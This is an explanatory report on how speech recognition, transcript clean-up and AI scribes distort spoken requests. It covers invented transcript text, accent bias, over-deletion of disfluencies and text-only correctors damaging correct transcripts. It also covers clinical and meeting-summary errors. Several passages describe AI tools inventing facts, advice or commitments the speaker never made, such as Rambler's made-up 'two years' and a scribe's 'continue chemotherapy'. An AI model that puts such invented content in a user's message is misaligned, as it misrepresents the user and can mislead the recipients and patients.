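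These results come from people reading scripts that a language model had written from the original tasks. Unscripted speakers hesitate, change their minds and leave things out. The WildClawBench runs, and therefore the correlations, used synthetic speech because running every human recording would have cost too much. WildClawBench's tasks are also much longer than most messages, with a median recording of nearly two minutes. OSWorld's runs used human speech and its median recording was under 12 seconds, so its loss of 3 to 6 points is probably the closer estimate for a short request. However, its tasks involve operating a computer, not writing to someone.

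This kind of research often uses synthetic speech. Of the 21 benchmarks that Negi and colleagues classed as testing outcomes, only 5 used real human speech. *VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on more than 6,000 synthetic spoken requests in English and six Indian languages. The agent had to choose a tool and fill in its details, such as a destination for a taxi. The best system, which combined Whisper with a language model, filled in the details correctly 60.6% of the time in English and 39.2% in the Indian languages.

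The English score includes the language model's own mistakes, so it can't be used to measure how much was lost to speech recognition alone. It is an average over five kinds of task, and was lowered by tasks that require several dependent steps, which scored only 10%. When the researchers replaced Whisper's transcripts with the correct text for the Indian languages other than Hindi, average scores rose by at least 24%. A recogniser built for Indian languages recovered roughly half of the performance lost to transcription errors in most of them.

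### Words nobody said

Recognition software can also produce a sentence that nobody said. Researchers call this hallucination, as they do with summaries. Koenecke and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2024 by running more than 13,000 clips through Whisper. The clips came from AphasiaBank, a research collection of speech from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and from a comparison group. As Zolkepli recounts in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied false authority.

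Part of Whisper works like a language model that uses the sound to help predict the next word. When the sound gives it little information, it produces text that is likely in general. The training data may make this worse. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) points out that nobody curated the data by hand, so it may pair silence, noise or music with unrelated text. That could explain why "Thank you for watching" is one of the phrases Whisper invents most often.

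Speech recognisers often produce text from audio that contains no speech. Zolkepli found that Whisper's large-v3 version wrote words for 62% of silent clips, 97% of music clips and 90% of clips of other sounds. Published rates vary a great deal with the audio and with what counts as text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which the same version produced text for 40.3% of non-speech recordings. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three newer recognisers produced text for 25% to 29% of noise files.

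For someone dictating a message, the relevant risk is in the pauses, where the surrounding software matters as much as the model. In the German interviews, each recording contained long silences while the other person talked. According to Schrottenbacher and colleagues, Whisper large-v3 inserted passages of five or more words 24.5 times per hour when it processed the full recordings, and 1.0 times per hour when other software first picked out the stretches with speech.

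Removing silence can also remove quiet speech, because a detector can mistake one for the other. In one Whisper set-up that Mansoor and colleagues tested, a detector that discarded apparent silence stopped the model from writing text for any of ten speechless clips, but raised the word error rate on whispered messages from 10.1% to 51.4%. Training a model to write nothing when there is no speech can also make it miss real speech. One Whisper variant in Zolkepli's tests wrote words for only 9% of non-speech sounds, but it recovered only 41% of phrases spoken by people or synthetic voices, compared with 70% for large-v3.

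Zolkepli got better results by training Whisper on both silence and spoken versions of the phrases it tends to add by mistake. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 83% of spoken phrases. It still wrote words for nearly half of a set of real recordings without voices. Most people would notice "Thank you for watching" in an email to a colleague, but they could easily overlook a stray "Thank you" at the end.

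### Whose requests get lost

Average error rates hide large differences between speakers. *TRIDENT* (2025) reports that in 2020 a team led by Koenecke tested five commercial systems and found average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. Those systems are now old, but the pattern persists. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2026) tested commercial recognisers on English from the US Pacific Northwest and found that differences in vowel pronunciation were associated with differences in error rates across ethnic groups, most strongly for African American speakers.

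Better models don't necessarily close the gap between native and second-language speakers. Roll and Graham, in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested ten models on more than 300 varieties of English. As models grew larger and became more accurate for native speakers, second-language speakers fell further behind in relative terms. For example, if the error rate fell from 10% to 4% for native speakers and from 15% to 8% for second-language speakers, both groups would see fewer errors, but the second-language rate would go from one and a half times the native rate to twice it.

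Speech recognition can lose details that messages depend on, such as names. *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That* (2026) tested 15 models on recordings of 78 people saying San Francisco street names, and about two in five transcriptions were wrong. Together AI's *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026) reports an 18% accuracy gap between people whose primary language is English and others. In recordings of real Nigerian English, *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) found an average word error rate of 28.9%, and transcription altered 40.7% of names and similar items. On synthetic speech meant to imitate a Nigerian accent, average word error rates were only 7.9% to 17.1%. The sentences were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that tests with synthetic accents can make recognition look better than it is.

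Speech recognition performs very poorly on some dialects. *TRIDENT* cites a study in which Whisper's large model had a word error rate of 89% on Jamaican Patois. Further training on Patois brought a smaller Whisper model's rate down to 30%, so much of the problem lay in the training data. On Emirati Arabic, all eleven systems that Mansoor and colleagues tested had word error rates between about 49% and 62% with default settings. However, Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so some of those errors may be acceptable alternative spellings.

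Speech impairments can lead speech recognition software to lose words or invent them. In the 2024 Whisper study, invented text was more common for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia because people with the condition may need more time to find a word.

Ray and Barres gave their simulated callers five synthetic voices, and each system's success rate differed by 15 to 28 points between its best and worst voice. None of the agents asked for more spelling or read back more details when talking to the voice it handled worst, though checking more often might help an agent compensate. The best voice wasn't the same for every system, and the researchers warn against drawing conclusions about groups of people from synthetic voices.

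## What goes wrong when spoken language is cleaned up?

Clean-up can change a message even when the recogniser got every word right. When people type, they usually delete their mistakes before sending, but when they speak, they correct themselves aloud. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) bases one of its tests of voice systems on this difference. To handle spoken corrections, clean-up software has to separate the words the speaker has withdrawn from the words they still mean. If it gets this wrong, it can leave the wrong day in the message or remove a word the recipient needed.

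### Thursday, no, Friday

Linguists call fillers, repetitions, false starts and self-corrections disfluencies. Researchers usually describe them with a scheme that Shriberg introduced in 1994, which *LARD* (2022) summarises. In "Thursday, no, Friday", the abandoned word "Thursday" is the reparandum, the editing signal "no" is the interregnum, and "Friday" is the repair. The interruption point is where the speaker breaks off, after "Thursday". Deleting the reparandum and the interregnum leaves the fluent version, as *Disfluency Detection using a Noisy Channel Model* (2018) explains.

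The rule is simple, but the parts can be hard to find. Speakers don't always give an editing signal. The correction patterns in *SpokenUS* (2026), a simulator of people talking to voice systems, include "Tuesday- no, Wednesday", where "no" is the signal, and "7pm... 8pm", which has none. In a plain transcript, "7pm 8pm" could be a correction or two suggested times. The repair can also repeat the reparandum exactly, as in "the the report", or be missing because the speaker abandoned the idea.

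The words a speaker abandons sometimes contain something the rest of the sentence needs. Suppose the speaker says, "Tell Priya the report will, no, tell her it'll be there Friday." Deleting only the abandoned words leaves "Tell her it'll be there Friday", which no longer mentions Priya or the report. A language model can put both back, but only by rewriting the sentence.

The same cues can also be part of the message. Someone replying to Tom might dictate, "You asked if we're meeting Thursday. No, Friday." The "no" answers Tom's question. Software that mistook it for a self-correction would write "You asked if we're meeting Friday", which misstates Tom's question and leaves out the answer.

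Deliberate repetition causes similar trouble. "I need it today, today" is more urgent than "I need it today". In "We need the figures, we need the sign-off", the second half could look like a correction of the first, though the speaker needs both. *Introducing Rhetorical Parallelism Detection* (2023), a study of repeated structures used for effect, notes that these structures share many linguistic features with self-corrections, because their matching parts often play similar roles in the sentence.

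A listener can often tell an emphatic "today, today" from a stumble by how it sounds. *End-to-End Speech Recognition and Disfluency Removal* (2020) suggests that cues like this could help software find disfluencies, but a plain transcript leaves these cues out.

### The case for cleaning up

Leaving every disfluency in a transcript also causes problems. In *Mind the Pause*, Kumar, Gain and Ekbal (2026) examined transcripts of podcasts and interviews in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, and found at least one disfluency in about 30% of sentences. They gave two language models the same material with and without disfluencies, and had native speakers rate the models' answers to 100 questions per language. Average ratings were 0.42 to 0.66 points lower on a five-point scale when the material contained disfluencies. Translation scores also fell by 2.0 to 4.7 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap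 with a human translation.

Both models were small, with about three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Neither averaged more than 2.8 out of 5 even on fluent text. Larger models would probably do better, so these results are weak evidence that today's leading agents need a separate clean-up step.

The study also shows that clean-up can remove too much. In one Hindi example, a speaker says, with some hesitation, roughly "but this double life is difficult". An older correction model removed the word for "but" along with the hesitations, while Kumar and colleagues' system kept it. Their system marks words that look disfluent, then uses a language model to rewrite the sentence. They trained that model with a penalty for reproducing marked words. Raters gave the system's Hindi output an average of 4.53 out of 5, compared with 3.89 for a simpler version. But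 they were told to judge only fluency and naturalness, not whether the meaning was accurate, so a smooth sentence that had lost its "but" could have received full marks.

Teleki, Janjur and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test in *Conversational Speech Reveals Structural Robustness Failures in SpeechLLM Backbones*. They gave language models human-made transcripts of English conversations in which annotators had marked the disfluencies. The models had to delete only those words, and any other deletion or rewording counted as an error.

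Models trained to reason through a problem before answering, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, tended to delete too many fluent words. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones from the same family, but they kept the family's tendency to delete too much or too little. Using a more capable model for drafting therefore doesn't guarantee more careful editing. The tested models are no longer current, and newer ones may behave differently.

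The models handled explicit self-corrections such as "Thursday, no, Friday" relatively well. They did worse on "uh", "um", "you know" and "I mean", which were among the easiest expressions for earlier, more specialised software to remove. Teleki and colleagues suspect that these expressions are too rare in the written text that language models learn from. Extra training raised GPT-4o-mini's combined score for correct and complete deletion from the mid-70s to the mid-90s, out of 100, but made it worse at school maths problems. For software that takes spoken commands, the researchers recommend a model that deletes too little over one that deletes too much.

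### Repaired words and damaged words

Clean-up software may also try to fix recognition errors, which means replacing words as well as deleting them. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, measured how often this makes a transcript worse. They divided the change in word error rate into three parts:

> improvement in word error rate = (words repaired − words damaged + extra words removed) ÷ words spoken

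A repaired word went from wrong to right during correction, and a damaged word went from right to wrong. The last part is negative if the corrector adds more extra words than it removes.

Suppose a transcript of a 100-word message has five wrong words, and the corrector fixes three of them but replaces three correct words with wrong ones. The word error rate is still 5%, but the new errors may be harder to notice because a language model tends to choose words that fit the sentence.

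The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, transcribe recordings and then correct its own transcripts. It made the corrections once from the text alone and once with the audio as well. The table shows how many of its error-free transcripts had at least one error after correction.

| Recordings | Text only | With audio |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian speech on scientific topics | 31.9% | 2.6% |
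| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% |
| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% |

In one medical recording, the speaker said "loss of hair" and the first transcript was correct. Gemini changed the phrase to "loss of hearing" when it didn't have the audio, but left it alone when it did. Either symptom could appear in a medical note, so the surrounding text offers little protection against this kind of mistake.

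On the medical recordings, the word error rate barely reflected this difference, because the text-only version damaged more words but also removed about a quarter of the first transcript's extra words. The version with audio left nearly all of them. Many of those extra words were only spelling differences, such as "post operative" where the reference had "postoperative".

Text-only correction sometimes helped with meaning as well. It corrected "forxa" to the drug name Forxiga, which the version with audio failed to do. Audio was more useful when Gemini corrected transcripts from a separate recogniser. With audio, Gemini repaired more words and damaged fewer than it did from text alone. In one case, Whisper had transcribed "seizure" as "see you soon", and Gemini restored the right word when it had the recording.

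The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the audio, because the instructions changed too. With text alone, Gemini was told to correct only likely mistakes and leave doubtful passages unchanged. With audio, it was told to transcribe more carefully, using the first transcript as a hint. The text-only prompt was stricter, so the wording probably doesn't explain the extra damage. The figures for natural speech also come from fairly few error-free transcripts and include changes that affect only spelling.

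A second model, Voxtral, did not show the same pattern. When it corrected its own transcripts from text alone, it rarely changed anything and improved only 1.5% to 3.8% of the faulty ones, compared with 24% to 28% for Gemini. Adding audio reduced the damage in some of Voxtral's tests and increased it in others. Kudryavtsev and colleagues suggest that adding audio keeps a model from editing too much when it would otherwise do so, but this is still a guess because it is based on only two models.

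Their models were fixing recognition errors, not removing fillers, so the percentages don't apply directly to dictation products. They are still a reason to care whether a product works from the audio, as the model behind Rambler does, or edits the text after transcription, as Wispr Flow's Smart Formatting does.

Extra checks can limit the damage from text-only correction. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) first asked a language model whether a sentence contained an error. If so, the model had to locate the error, consider how the word sounded and choose a replacement, which a final check could reject. On a set of Chinese recordings, this process fixed 383 faulty sentences and broke 98 correct ones.

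### When the system acts before the correction

An agent that can handle self-corrections can still act before the speaker makes one. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six voice agents on 100 recordings from 12 people requesting things like flight searches and account changes. Twenty-one of the tasks included a self-correction. An agent succeeded only if it used exactly the right tools and got every detail right.

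| System | All tasks | Tasks with a self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 59% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 47% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 35% |
| Ultravox | 41% | 35% |
| Grok | 43% | 29% |
| Whisper followed by GPT-4o | 45% | 18% |

Lin and colleagues stress that even the best system, GPT-Realtime, failed on more than 40% of the tasks with a self-correction. But it failed about as often across all tasks, so the corrections may not have been its main problem. By contrast, the success rate of the chain of Whisper and GPT-4o fell by more than half on tasks with self-corrections. The samples are small, as every score in the right-hand column matches a whole number out of 17, so a different result on one recording would change a score by about six percentage points.

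In one task, the user changed the destination from Rome to Milan and the date from 1 June to 3 June. Gemini Live 3.1 searched for Rome because it started its flight search more than two seconds before the user finished speaking. The Whisper chain also searched for Rome, because GPT-4o never received the new destination. Whisper had finalised the first part of the transcript before the correction arrived.

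The same two programs did far better in Liu, Hou and colleagues' *VocalBench-DF* (2025), which used synthetic speech based on 2,300 factual questions. In the correction test, a speaker might ask for the capital of Italy, say "No, wait, I mean", and ask for the capital of France. Whisper followed by GPT-4o kept 99% of its normal accuracy on this test. Repeated sounds and words cut its accuracy to 83% of the normal level.

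Timing probably explains much of the gap between the two studies, although answering a question is also easier than completing a chain of bookings. Liu and colleagues' test used complete recordings, so the correction was already in the transcript when GPT-4o began. This is encouraging for tools like Rambler, which also wait for the whole utterance. They should usually handle a simple change of day correctly, provided the recogniser gets both days right.

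Some models that take speech as direct input handled corrections well but failed at other kinds of restart. Qwen3-Omni-Instruct kept 98% of its normal accuracy after a correction. When the speaker began with something irrelevant, said "Let's start over" and then asked the question, the model kept only 29%.

Some early dialogue systems could undo such premature steps. According to Xu and colleagues, they stored provisional interpretations as linked units, so that correcting one could update every part of the system that depended on it. An email agent would need to do the same for a recipient it had already looked up or a date it had already entered in a form.

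A correction can also make an agent lose track of the rest of the job. *IHBench* (2026), a set of tests for interrupted conversations, gives an example in which a user interrupts to remove a hyphen from an email address. In the faulty response, the assistant accepts the new address but forgets the summary it was about to send. Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* that systems struggled to handle corrections smoothly over several turns.

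### Words for the recipient, words for the software

Clean-up software can also mistake part of a message for an instruction to edit it. Suppose a manager dictates, "The slides look good. Make the introduction shorter." The second sentence is meant for the colleague who made the slides, but a tool that accepts spoken edits might shorten the message and leave the request out.

Language models are prone to this because they learn to respond to requests, and the text they clean up may contain one. Fang and colleagues saw this when they used a plain prompt to request corrected text and nothing else. Given the transcript "where is the nist hotel", a model returned an apology for being unable to answer the question. In another case, it continued the speaker's passage with a line of its own.

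On the Chinese recordings, the plain prompt raised the character error rate from 5.06% to 53.10%, mostly because the model added text. The model, DeepSeek-V2, dates from 2024, and current models probably follow such a prompt more reliably. But a product like Rambler can't tell its model to ignore requests, because users are supposed to be able to make them.

Rambler turned some of Brunelle's notes to himself into finished text with invented details. Besides the request for citations, he dictated, "Calculate and mention how long I've been running GrapheneOS", referring to a version of Android that he uses. Rambler wrote, "I've been running GrapheneOS for about two years now." He had been running it for 14 months. Another note reminded him to expand on the lack of a live preview, and Rambler turned it into an argument about why this was risky that included claims he hadn't made.

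These reports come from one user, who chose them to make a case against the feature. His notes were also unusually easy to misread, since people do ask writing assistants to "calculate" or "expand" things. Even so, Rambler made two separate errors in the GrapheneOS example. It treated a note as a request, then supplied a number without the information needed to calculate it, so the answer would have been wrong even if Brunelle had wanted the calculation.

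Wispr Flow describes smaller mistakes on its help page. The company says Smart Formatting may remove a "so" at the start of a sentence, or repetition and emphasis that the speaker intended. Losing "so" usually does little harm, but in "Dana's ill. So I'm coming alone", the word shows that Dana's illness is why the speaker is coming alone.

Dictation software can mistake ordinary words for punctuation commands. In Flow, a word that sounds like "comma", such as "Kama", can become a punctuation mark. Numbers also require guesswork. "One two five degrees" becomes "125°", which would be wrong if the speaker meant a range.

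When a speaker spells out a correction, Flow replaces the earlier word only if the spelled version sounds similar. This suits someone who says "Catherine" and then spells "K-A-T-H-R-Y-N". But if someone says "Send it to Rob" and then spells "R-A-H-U-L" after changing their mind, Flow would presumably leave "Rob" in the message. The company also suggests rephrasing to avoid words that also work as punctuation commands, so speakers have to remember which ordinary words those are.

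## What is left out or invented when speech is condensed?

Clean-up is meant to delete only the words a speaker has withdrawn or never needed. Condensing also deletes words the speaker did mean, because a message or record is usually shorter than the talk behind it. A transcript should be faithful to what people said, but *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that turning a transcript into a record takes judgement about what is relevant and what is safe to leave out.

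### Conditions, exceptions and reasons

A draft of the Priya request can look complete without "as long as Sam sends the figures," and nothing would prompt Priya to ask about Sam. If "on Friday" were missing instead, she would probably ask when to expect the report.

How much a condition matters also depends on facts the request may not contain. Priya doesn't need to hear about the figures if Sam sent them an hour ago, but they are the most important part of the message if Sam is away until Monday. An agent that knows neither fact can't judge how much the condition matters, so keeping it is safer.

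Exceptions and reasons are just as easy to cut. "The office is open on Monday, except for the third floor" is still a complete sentence without its last five words, but some people will arrive to find a locked door. If "I can't do Monday because the van's in the garage" is shortened to "I can't do Monday", Leo won't know that lending his van would solve the problem.

Standard forms probably make these losses more likely. In *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) tested software that extracts tasks from meetings. They asked a language model for two facts about each task: what someone needs to do and who is responsible. The model could mention a condition in the task description, but the form had no separate field for one.

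### What physicians found in AI-written notes

The best evidence on condensed speech comes from medicine. An AI scribe (or ambient scribe) records a clinician's conversation with a patient, transcribes it and drafts a note for the patient's record. The clinician then reviews and signs the draft, much as a speaker approves a message.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis. Over two months in 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. They looked for missing information that they would have included, details from the visit that the draft included wrongly or attributed to the wrong person, and hallucinations (details that nobody had discussed). They also looked for bias that might lead to unfair treatment. They rated the harm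 that each error could cause if left uncorrected, from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk).

| Type of error | Notes with the error | Notes where it rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Wrong inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |

Of the notes, 68% raised no concerns, while 19 (5.3%) contained at least one error rated 4 or 5, the top two ratings for seriousness. Omissions were more common than hallucinations but less often serious. 11% of omissions were rated 4 or 5, compared with 22% of hallucinations. One draft wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, and another included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which wasn't part of the plan. But some omissions mattered just as much. One draft left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of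 medication.

Some drafts lost a condition or changed what a date was counted from. A physician told a patient to continue a medicine under certain conditions, and the draft reduced this to "take for one month". Another physician wanted a blood test one week before the follow-up appointment, but in the draft the test was due in one week. Both shortened instructions look complete, and a patient could follow either exactly and still do the wrong thing. The physicians rated these errors only 2 out of 5.

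In one draft, the scribe also added a condition, "increase dose if symptoms improve", that contradicted the treatment plan. This received a 3.

The table includes only errors rated 1 or higher. One example of an error rated 0 is advice about substance abuse that the physician never gave, so the true share of notes with invented material was probably above 11.5%.

### Two error rates from one review

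Other studies report much higher error rates. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026), a review of research on AI scribes, cites one study in which 70% of draft notes had at least one error and another in which 26.3% of key clinical elements were missing or wrong. The two studies measured different things.

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested two commercial scribes on scripts made from recordings of 11 real outpatient visits. A researcher and a medical resident read the scripts aloud as patient and physician, and the scribes produced 44 draft notes. Residents found 127 errors in 31 of the notes (70%), and 88 of the errors (69%) were omissions. The researchers didn't rate how serious the errors were, so either a missing detail in a physical examination or an unnecessary remark could put a note among the 70%.

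The 26.3% figure comes from *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (2025). Anderson, Mohan and colleagues played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five digital scribes, then graded the notes against lists of key elements that two clinical experts had prepared for each visit. An element counted as an error if it was missing, wrong or only partly right. Omissions made up about three-quarters of the errors.

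One free product raised the average considerably. It got 46.1% of elements wrong or left them out, while the four commercial products ranged from 16.7% to 23.3% and averaged about 21%. The free product's notes were also the shortest, at 271 words on average, but length can't be the whole explanation, because the commercial product with the shortest notes had the fewest omissions of all.

The table shows how the main studies differ. One of them, *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, tested a scribe that processed video as well as sound during simulated medication histories.

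| Study | What counted as an error | Who or what set the standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | An omission, wrong inclusion, hallucination or bias that carried some risk | The physician who saw the patient | 32% of notes had one |
| Biro and colleagues | Any omission, addition, wrong statement, or irrelevant or misplaced text | The resident who played the physician | 70% of notes had one |
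| Anderson and colleagues | A key element that was missing, wrong or partly right | An expert checklist | 26.3% of elements |
| *Vision-Enabled AI scribes* | A missing or wrong item | A human-written record | 2% of items |

Differences in the unit of counting alone can produce most of this spread. Suppose a note has 60 items, and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error in the note is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. The same scribe would therefore have an error rate of 2% per item and about 70% per note.

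Error counts also depend on how each study defines an error. Biro and colleagues included text that was true but irrelevant, such as a note that, in one resident's words, "harped on the steroid injections which doesn't matter", and such text made up 15% of their errors. In the Davis pilot, an omission was anything missing from the draft that the physician would have included, so two physicians with different habits could judge the same draft differently.

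Some studies use ratings instead of error counts, which can make the results sound better. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, report that clinicians in a Hawaii pilot gave 86.6% of 494 AI-drafted notes a 4 or 5 out of 5 for accuracy. Only 40.5% received a 5, meaning "extremely" accurate, and the ratings don't show how many of the other notes contained an error. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, judged the notes from all six products they tested to be good or excellent, but no product was consistently free of errors.

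### Omissions that nobody counts

Physicians who audit their own notes can count only the errors they notice. If the draft omits a symptom the patient mentioned and the physician has forgotten it too, the note will appear complete. In the Davis pilot, physicians typically evaluated the notes about four hours after the visit and may have seen other patients in between.

The studies are at least consistent with this problem. Omissions made up 45% of the errors in the Davis pilot, compared with 69% for Biro and colleagues and 76% for Anderson and colleagues, whose tests used scripts or checklists. The comparison is loose because the Davis physicians recorded each type of error only once per note, however many omissions the note had. Still, their estimate that 18% of notes lacked something important is more likely to be too low than too high. Taylor and colleagues suggest that in future evaluations,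 several reviewers should compare notes with visit transcripts.

A checklist has a different weakness, because whoever writes it decides in advance what is important, and a good physician might reasonably leave some of that out. This may partly explain why error rates are so high in studies that use checklists.

Clinicians' own notes also leave things out. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, with each pair covering the same appointment, one note by a clinician and one by an AI scribe. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 out of 5, against 3.94) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83), though with only 18 pairs the difference in accuracy could easily be chance. An AI scribe's omissions may be no worse overall than those in the clinicians' notes it replaces.

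### Advice that nobody gave

Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe an addition to a draft note at their heart clinic in Amsterdam. A patient had talked about their history of cancer, and the note included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy". The cardiologist was not treating the cancer, but a reader of the signed note would have taken this as the cardiologist's advice.

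Chemotherapy presumably came up in the conversation, but the scribe invented a recommendation and a person who had made it. The format may have contributed, since a clinical note normally ends with a plan and a language model can fill that section with something that sounds suitable. According to Kuhn, scribes draft from instructions about the form of the note as well as from the transcript.

A fact can also be attributed to the wrong person when speech is condensed. Kuhn warns that a clinician's question can be recorded as the patient's statement, or a relative's illness as the patient's own. In the Davis pilot, one draft listed an anxiety medicine as the patient's when it was the spouse's.

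In the most dangerous error Anderson and colleagues found, the free product turned a firm plan into a conditional one. The simulated patient had pneumonia and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the physician wanted to admit the patient at once and start a specific antibiotic. The draft listed admission only as something to consider and delayed antibiotics until tests confirmed an infection. Condensing can therefore weaken an instruction as well as make it sound more certain.

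Most of the note errors in this study seem to have arisen after transcription, so better speech recognition would not have prevented them. The four products that produced full transcripts made about 14 significant transcription errors per visit, about three of which affected the note. The average note, including notes from the free product, had about 16 errors.

The products also differed in which key elements they reported correctly. Only 36% of the elements were correct in all five products' notes, and 4% were correct in none. The other 60% were correct in at least one product's notes but missing or wrong in another's. Most of these errors were therefore avoidable, because the recording contained enough information for at least one product to get the element right.

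Access to other records can improve a draft. If someone said only "diuretic", the scribe in Amsterdam could look up the name and dose of the prescribed drug in the patient's chart. This is useful as long as the chart is current.

### Social workers and the people in their records

In Britain, 85 local authorities use similar tools to write up social workers' conversations with people in care, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from the British charity CARE. The briefing also mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records.

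The figure of 85 comes from a February 2026 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), the researchers interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities, as well as senior staff who buy and evaluate the tools. They analysed the interviews by theme, so the study can show what kinds of errors worry social workers but not how often those errors occur.

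The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reports that social workers take full responsibility for AI note-taking tools but differ widely in how reliable they think the tools are. They may also face "professional or legal repercussions" for inaccurate notes, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute writes in *Scribe and prejudice* (2026) that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people they support, but that poorly reviewed notes could have serious consequences.

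These records can harm someone who neither wrote nor approved the draft, and so can an ordinary message that mentions another person. If an agent shortens "as long as Sam sends the figures" to "I'm still waiting for Sam", Priya may blame Sam for the delay, even if Sam isn't late.

### Tasks for people who weren't there

Meeting summaries often list tasks and the people responsible for them. In one of the meetings that Porada and colleagues used, Darren was supposed to deliver a document about an enclosure by Friday. The software assigned the task to "Ryan", who wasn't at the meeting, even though its instructions were to write "Unassigned" if it had no name.

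The researchers work for Otter.ai, a company that makes meeting software. They generated the meetings with language models and synthetic voices, so they knew exactly who was responsible for each task. A system built from OpenAI models assigned 49% of tasks correctly from the audio alone, and 69% when it also had voice samples, lists of names, emails and slides. Adding only summaries of earlier meetings made almost no difference.

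A system built from Google's Gemini models improved from 7% to 63%. The two systems' scores aren't comparable, because the researchers accepted partial matches for OpenAI's system but required exact names for Gemini's. The 7% score doesn't mean that Gemini invented names for the other 93% of tasks, because an "Unassigned" label would also count as an error, even though it wouldn't mislead anyone.

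Zoom user roasterboy (2025) reported the same kind of mistake in a support forum post, *AI Companion and hallucinations*. The user said a summary had given a task to someone who hadn't attended and whose name wasn't in the transcript.

Sometimes a model invents the task itself. In *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026), three language models answered questions about 20 real meetings. Another program wrote the questions, using each model's failures to choose which kinds to try next. The best model, GPT-5.2-chat, failed on 5.2% of questions and the weakest, GPT-4.1-mini, on 15.3%. Ordinary questions would probably produce fewer failures. A language model graded the answers and sorted the 1,049 failures by type.

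About 16% of the failures attributed a statement to the wrong person, and 10% involved a task that the model had invented or made too specific. For example, a general discussion could become a task with an owner and a deadline. Wrong attributions declined more than invented or overly specific tasks as models improved. The published percentages work out to about 102 wrong attributions for GPT-4.1-mini and 19 for GPT-5.2-chat, a drop of more than 80%. Invented or overly specific tasks fell only from about 52 to 28, and GPT-4.1, the middle model, had about 29. A model that tracks speakers better can evidently still invent tasks. All three models are now old, so the numbers may have changed.

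GPT-5.2-chat did worse on informal talk than on formal debate, failing on 7.0% of questions about product design meetings and 3.4% of those about parliamentary sessions, where people speak in turn and follow set procedures.

### From long conversations to short requests

The error rates for clinical notes and meetings don't apply directly to short spoken requests. Anderson and colleagues' simulated visits averaged 13 minutes, probably around 2,000 words of speech, and the notes averaged 444 words. A scribe has to leave out most of such a conversation. The Priya request has 37 words and the flawed draft email has 36, so the agent didn't need to condense anything. But the draft left out the seven words about Sam and used 15 to offer a call. An agent can usually keep every condition in a short request and still write a short message.

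Long, rambling requests are closer to the cases covered by the clinical evidence. Someone who talks for three minutes about a problem with a landlord may want a five-sentence email, so the agent has to choose which reasons, complaints and requests to include, much as a clinical scribe does.

Confusion about who said what should be rare when only one person speaks. But a request can mention several people, and the agent has to match each of them with the right action. In "Ask Leo if Dana could cover my Monday shift", Leo, Dana and the speaker each have a different role. A contact list can help with their names, but it doesn't show who has agreed to do something.

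A person giving an instruction can also say directly what matters, as in "make sure she knows it depends on Sam". Patients don't normally speak to the scribe this way, although Kuhn advises clinicians to say their findings and reasoning aloud so that the software can record them. But people in a long conversation often return to an important point, which gives a scribe several chances to record it, whereas the speaker in the Priya example mentions Sam only once.

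## Why do drafts promise more than the speaker did?

The flawed email to Priya made a firm promise and offered a call, neither of which the speaker had asked for. An agent can add commitments like these in three ways. It can drop a hedge, so that "I'll try" becomes "I will". It can fill a gap the speaker left, for example by turning "Friday" into "Friday by noon". Or it can bring in material from elsewhere, such as an email from last spring in which the speaker promised Priya slides with a report.

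Anyone who compares the request with the draft can see that "I'll try" has been dropped. "By noon" has no source. The promise about the slides can look well founded because it has a real source, though that source belongs to another occasion.

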